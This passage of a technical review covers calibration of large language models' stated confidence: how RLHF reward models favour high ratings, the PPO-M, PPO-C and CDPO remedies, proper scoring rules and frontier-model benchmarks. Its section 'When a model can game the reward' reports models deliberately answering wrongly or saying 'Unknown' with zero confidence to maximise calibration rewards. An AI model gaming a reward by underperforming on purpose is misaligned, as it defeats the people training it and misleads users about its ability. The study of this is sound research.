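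*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* provides the more useful figures for stated confidence, from a baseline in which Qwen3-8B was trained with a reward for correctness alone. On math benchmarks like the training data, accuracy plus ECE rose from 93.7% before training to 95.7% after. On general reasoning benchmarks it rose from 92.3% to 95.4%, although accuracy fell slightly. Both increases are larger than the one-point average increase under ordinary PPO, and a preference for confident answers cannot have caused them.

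Training could make a model overconfident even without rewarding its confidence ratings. Qwen3-8B fairly often rated its right answers higher than its wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.72 on math. Training it to produce answers like its right ones would therefore also produce more of the answers it rates highly, including wrong ones of the same type. Something similar could happen in ordinary PPO, where the reward model scores answers without ratings. The one-point increase under ordinary PPO is therefore weak evidence that the reward model's preference causes overconfidence. The five-point increase on Llama with confidence prompts is much stronger evidence.

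#### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), argue that the usual way of grading answers encourages models to bluff. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right expects p points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should guess however small p is. If each wrong answer costs k points instead, guessing pays only when

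p − k(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > k/(1 + k)

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%.

This explains well why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains high confidence ratings less well, because a grader that ignores the rating gives an average score of p whether the model writes "Confidence: 2" or "Confidence: 10". The incentive could still affect ratings indirectly, if a model that learns never to say "I don't know" also reports higher confidence when asked for a number. None of the experiments here tests this.

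#### The reward model's share

The results from Leng and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much overconfidence the reward model could explain. After ordinary PPO, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 35 points for Llama and 37 for Mistral. The increase in confidence during PPO accounted for about one point of each gap, and some of that may be a side effect of reinforcement learning in general. When training included confidence prompts, the increase accounted for 5.6 of 40 points for Llama and 1.5 of 37 for Mistral.

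These shares are small partly because the SFT models' ratings were already close to the top of the scale and could not rise much. A preference that pushes ratings almost to the top is still strong, and it could produce a much larger increase in a model that began with moderate ratings. The estimate also leaves out the penalty on hedges, and the calibration tests did not measure how that penalty affects ordinary answers.

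### Stated confidence in frontier models

Tests of frontier models in 2026 show that overconfidence varies widely between developers, and even between models from the same developer. None of the tests includes a version of the model from before RLHF, so they can't show whether RLHF caused the overconfidence.

In the July 2026 benchmark by ffrench-Constant, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Opus was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, about twice the random guesser's 0.1875. Nearly all its ratings were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%. Within each generation the larger model did better, but newer models did not always beat older ones.

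Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested later models on 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, asking each question three times. When the models received only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Fable 5 was much better calibrated in that range. Its 97 answers with a confidence of at least 90% averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time, though the 20 answers it rated in the 80s were right only 65% of the time.

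On an easier test in the same paper, which involved reading charts, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and stated an average confidence of 97.9%. Its confidence was nearly the same on the document questions, where its accuracy was 14 points lower. The model seems to report about 98% confidence however hard the questions are, much as Llama reported 10 out of 10, so it looks well calibrated when the questions are easy enough.

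The exact gaps are somewhat uncertain because the test had only 41 questions and Sánchez found that the automatic grader marked some right answers wrong, for instance when a date was in a different format. When six models had to search the full set of documents, 72% of their answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more. After provisional rescoring, the share fell to about 50%.

Models are more overconfident on harder questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 expert-level questions, and models give a confidence rating with each answer. Its calibration error is like ECE but uses the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. At release, every model tested had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80%. By February 2026, according to figures from Scale AI in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last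 Exam*, Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 46% and an accuracy of 34%, GPT-5 Pro had 49% and 32%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 50% and 46%.

Part of the improvement comes from getting more questions right. The exam also exaggerates overconfidence somewhat, because its makers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, and some of the official answers are probably wrong. Still, an error of 46% for Opus 4.6 is hard to reconcile with its underconfidence on the July benchmark unless its calibration depends heavily on the questions.

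## Correcting the reward

Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's bias against hedges by deleting a direction from its activations, but they did not train a language model with the result. Leng and colleagues trained language models with two other methods. PPO-M retrains the reward model, and PPO-C recalculates its scores without retraining it. Both use only the preference data already used in RLHF, without labels for which answers are correct.

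### Retraining the reward model

PPO-M starts from an ordinary comparison between a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. As in their RewardBench test, Leng and colleagues add the confidence prompt to the question, which gives x̂, and give each response a random high rating h in one version and a random low rating l in another. They then fine-tune an existing reward model on the four versions to minimize

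L = −E[log σ(R(x̂, y_c, h) − R(x̂, y_c, l)) + log σ(R(x̂, y_r, l) − R(x̂, y_r, h))]

The loss falls when the reward model scores the chosen response higher with a high confidence rating than with a low one, and the rejected response higher with a low rating than with a high one. The loss doesn't compare the two responses with each other, so the model's ability to tell better responses from worse ones has to come from its original training. The retrained Llama reward model kept this ability, picking the chosen response in 2,442 of the original RewardBench pairs, compared with 2,460 before retraining.

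Suppose responses of a certain kind win their comparisons with probability q. If the data contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, the loss is smallest when

R(x̂, y, h) − R(x̂, y, l) = log[q/(1 − q)]

So the retrained model should favor a high rating whenever the response is more likely than not to win. This makes sense only if the losing response is bad, but when both responses are good, one still has to lose. Leng and colleagues therefore kept only pairs with a large gap in quality scores, about 2,500 from each dataset. Four of their twelve datasets had no such scores, so they sampled pairs from those at random and probably included some of similar quality.

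The table shows how often the Llama reward model favored the high rating over the low one.

| Response | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 2,785 to 177 | 1,127 to 1,855 |
| Chosen | 2,908 to 76 | 1,915 to 1,069 |

The retrained model no longer prefers high confidence ratings regardless of a response's quality, but it has also lost much of its preference for them on good answers. It favors a low rating on 62% of rejected responses and a high rating on 64% of chosen ones, although it can pick the better of two responses 82% of the time. Judging a single response, as a confidence rating requires, is probably harder than ranking two.

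### Recalculating the reward

PPO-C removes the rating from the response before the reward model scores it, so a preference for high ratings has nothing to act on. It then brings the rating back through a formula:

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δr)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score without the rating, s is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w sets the strength of the adjustment. Δr is a running average of scores. At each step, it moves a tenth of the way towards the latest batch's average.

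If w = 2 and Δr = 0.4, an answer that scores 1.0, which is above average, gets a reward of 1.6 with a rating of 10 but only 0.64 with a rating of 2. An answer that scores −0.2 gets −0.8 with a rating of 10 and 0.16 with a rating of 2.

The average has to be updated throughout training. When Leng and colleagues fixed Δr at its starting value, Llama's ECE on CommonsenseQA with direct answers was 0.225, compared with 0.046 with the moving average. PPO with confidence prompts had produced 0.222, so the fixed version was no better than no correction. This is probably because PPO raises scores during training, so almost every answer soon scores above the old average and the formula rewards high confidence ratings on all of them.

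At w = 2, the value in the main experiments, the formula simplifies to

r = Δr + 2s(r̂ − Δr)

An answer that the model rates 0 therefore receives a reward of Δr regardless of its quality. The model can get an average reward for a bad answer by rating it 0, but it then gains nothing by improving the answer. If w were above 2, a worse answer rated 0 would receive a higher reward than a better answer rated 0.

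This may be why general ability declines as w grows. Leng and colleagues measured general ability with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. When they raised w from 0.5 to 2 on Llama, ECE on CommonsenseQA improved from 0.155 to 0.046, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.03 to 7.87 and the Arena-Hard score from 14.7 to 13.7.

### Lower ratings or better ones

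The next table averages each model's 12 calibration comparisons and adds the two tests of general ability.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PPO | 0.592 | 0.355 | 0.562 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| Llama, PPO-M | 0.602 | 0.315 | 0.564 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| Llama, PPO-C | 0.597 | 0.271 | 0.558 | 7.87 | 13.7 |
| Mistral, PPO | 0.595 | 0.369 | 0.548 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
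| Mistral, PPO-M | 0.596 | 0.299 | 0.559 | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| Mistral, PPO-C | 0.597 | 0.324 | 0.568 | 7.92 | 11.4 |

Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-M lowered ECE in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and PPO-C lowered it in all 24. Neither method reduced average accuracy. The changes in general ability were small; some were gains and others losses.

The results don't support the paper's further claim that both methods consistently raise AUC. PPO-M raised AUC in 13 of 24 comparisons and PPO-C in 16, and the averages barely changed. The confidence ratings fell, but they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones hardly better than before.

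On TruthfulQA, Leng and colleagues examined the probabilities the models assigned to possible ratings. The PPO model favored 10 and the PPO-M model favored 9. A model that switched from rating every answer 10 to rating every answer 9 would cut its ECE by 0.10 wherever its accuracy was 90% or less, without learning anything about its mistakes. PPO-M's average improvement was smaller, 0.04 on Llama and 0.07 on Mistral. Its best-looking result, Mistral on SciQ with direct answers, had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUC of 0.509. Accuracy was 88.8%, so rating every answer 9 would have given an ECE of 0.012.

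PPO-M compares more favorably with PPO that uses confidence prompts. That version of PPO cut Llama's average AUC to 0.522, while PPO-M kept it at 0.564, so retraining the reward model prevented the drop.

Using both methods together failed. On Llama, the combination had a higher ECE than ordinary PPO in seven of 12 comparisons. Leng and colleagues suggest that the retrained reward model scores responses poorly once PPO-C has removed their ratings, because it learned from responses that included ratings.

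### The DPO version

CDPO adds the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the DPO loss. In DPO the language model is its own reward model, so these terms act directly on its ratings, making a high rating more likely after a chosen response and less likely after a rejected one. Under PPO-M, by contrast, the language model has to write a low rating by chance before the reward model can favor it.

Leng and colleagues took a Mistral model already trained with DPO and trained it further on the PPO-M data. As a control, they ran ordinary DPO on the same pairs without ratings. The results are averages over 12 comparisons, with Arena-Hard scores added.

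| Mistral model | ECE | AUC | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.362 | 0.558 | 13.4 |
| DPO with the extra data | 0.283 | 0.575 | 14.3 |
| CDPO | 0.224 | 0.633 | 15.9 |

CDPO is the only remedy in the paper that clearly makes ratings more informative. Its AUC was higher than the original DPO model's in all 12 comparisons, and again in all 12 on Llama. On TruthfulQA with direct answers, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.291 to 0.104 with CDPO, compared with 0.212 for the control.

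The control produced more than half of the average drop in ECE, even though its data contained no ratings. Accuracy rose by only about one point, so the extra round of DPO apparently lowered stated confidence by several points. This is some evidence against the claim that preference training raises stated confidence, though these pairs were selected for large differences in quality and may not be typical.

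Llama lost some general ability with CDPO. Its Arena-Hard score dropped from 15.9 to 14.7, while its MT-Bench score stayed level. The control's Arena-Hard score also dropped, to 15.2, so the data account for part of the loss.

### Proper scoring rules as rewards

A deeper limitation of PPO-C's formula is that it is linear in s, so the best rating is 10 when the answer's expected score is above Δr and 0 when it is below. The model still gives moderate ratings only because the drift penalty and the short training run keep it from reaching this optimum, so good calibration depends partly on when training stops.

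A proper scoring rule doesn't have this problem. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the reward be the negative Brier score, −(s − z)². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

−p(1 − s)² − (1 − p)s² = −(s − p)² − p(1 − p)

which is highest at s = p. With p = 0.7, a confidence of 1 earns −0.30 on average and a confidence of 0.7 earns −0.21. Under a linear reward that pays s for a right answer and −s for a wrong one, the same reports would earn 0.40 and 0.28, and the exaggeration would pay.

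In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added this term to the usual reward for correctness, giving z − (s − z)². A model that reports s = p then receives an average reward of p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many answers would be uncertain.

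On HotpotQA, the model trained with a reward for correctness alone reached 63.0% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50, the same values it would get by stating full confidence every time. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1%, ECE 0.03 and AUC 0.69. On math, the combined reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost the same accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward and not from the prompt, which also asked the model to analyze its uncertainty. Without that analysis, the HotpotQA model trained with the combined reward still had an ECE of 0.09, while adding the analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

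The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. On six datasets it was not trained on, the HotpotQA model had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-only model and 0.40 for the pretrained one. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score, which gives a reward of log s for a right answer and log(1 − s) for a wrong one, where s is the model's stated confidence. The model writes its answer first, and the training affects only the confidence rating. The paper also includes PPO-M and PPO-C as baselines on TriviaQA, which is the most direct comparison between the two approaches.

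| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, untrained | 63.1% | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| PPO-M | 57.5% | 0.326 | 0.527 |
| PPO-C | 52.6% | 0.361 | 0.544 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 63.1% | 0.023 | 0.859 |

The gap is large, but the comparison was uneven because Rewarding Doubt trained on TriviaQA questions with their correct answers, while neither baseline needs correct answers. The method's results were more modest on subjects it had not trained on. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, ECE did not improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after), though AUC rose from 0.543 to 0.639.

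Even a proper scoring rule can only reward ratings that the model actually writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* derives the consequence. If the model gives rating i with probability π_i, the training signal on that rating is

π_i(u_i − J)

where u_i is the rating's expected reward and J is the model's current average. A rating that the model gives once in a thousand answers gets at most a thousandth of the possible push, however good it would be. The same logic applies to PPO-M and PPO-C, and would help explain a shift from 10 to 9 instead of to 5.

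In the paper's experiments, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell during training with the reward from Damani and colleagues, but its AUC did not rise, because the model moved between a few high confidence ratings. On the math test sets, however, the finished model had a higher AUC than the original, at 0.82 against 0.72. Adding a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale, lowered the final ECE from 14.5 to 8.6 points on math and from 31.2 to 18.2 on general reasoning.

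### When a model can game the reward

Rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a new risk, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. This strategy earns 0, the highest possible score, under the Brier reward alone.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out when this pays. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The model has no incentive to answer wrongly if

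f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0

for every c between 0 and 1, and if f is at least as large as g as c approaches 0. The reward from Damani and colleagues passes. Doubling its Brier term gives f(c) = 1 − 2(1 − c)² and g(c) = −2c², which satisfy the equation but fail at low confidence, where f is −1 and g is 0. The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes 2p² − p. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so on hard questions a deliberate error pays better.

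Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
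| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on harder questions, as the theory predicts. Some models trained with rewards that could be gamed answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled term reduced accuracy to almost zero on one math dataset but had hardly any effect on another. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem by holding the answer fixed while they train the confidence rating.

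### Correct answers or preferences

Proper scoring rules need a value for z, and most chatbot requests have no answer key to supply one. PPO-M, PPO-C and CDPO have the advantage of working with any prompt for which preference data or a reward model exists, including requests for advice or an essay. But a preference-based reward changes what the rating means, because it teaches the model to estimate whether people, or a model of their preferences, would rate its answer highly. If raters like a fluent answer that is mistaken, the correct rating would still be 9.

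Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, tried a middle course for longer texts. Their models attach a rating from 0 to 10 to every sentence, and a separate language model checks each sentence against supporting evidence and gives it a factuality score f. The main part of the reward for a sentence with confidence c is a rescaled version of

f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)

which is highest at c = f. Because the model writes its ratings as it goes, the method is about 20 times faster than estimating confidence by sampling many answers and comparing them. It still needs evidence for every training question, and any systematic mistakes by the fact-checker become part of what the model learns to predict.

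The two families of methods differ in both the source of the signal and the shape of the reward, and none of these experiments varies only one of them. An experiment could change only the shape by training PPO-C with a Brier reward, setting z to 1 whenever an answer's score is above Δr. This method would still need no answer key, and it would remove the pull towards ratings of 0 and 10. If AUC stayed near 0.56, the preference signal would probably be the bottleneck.
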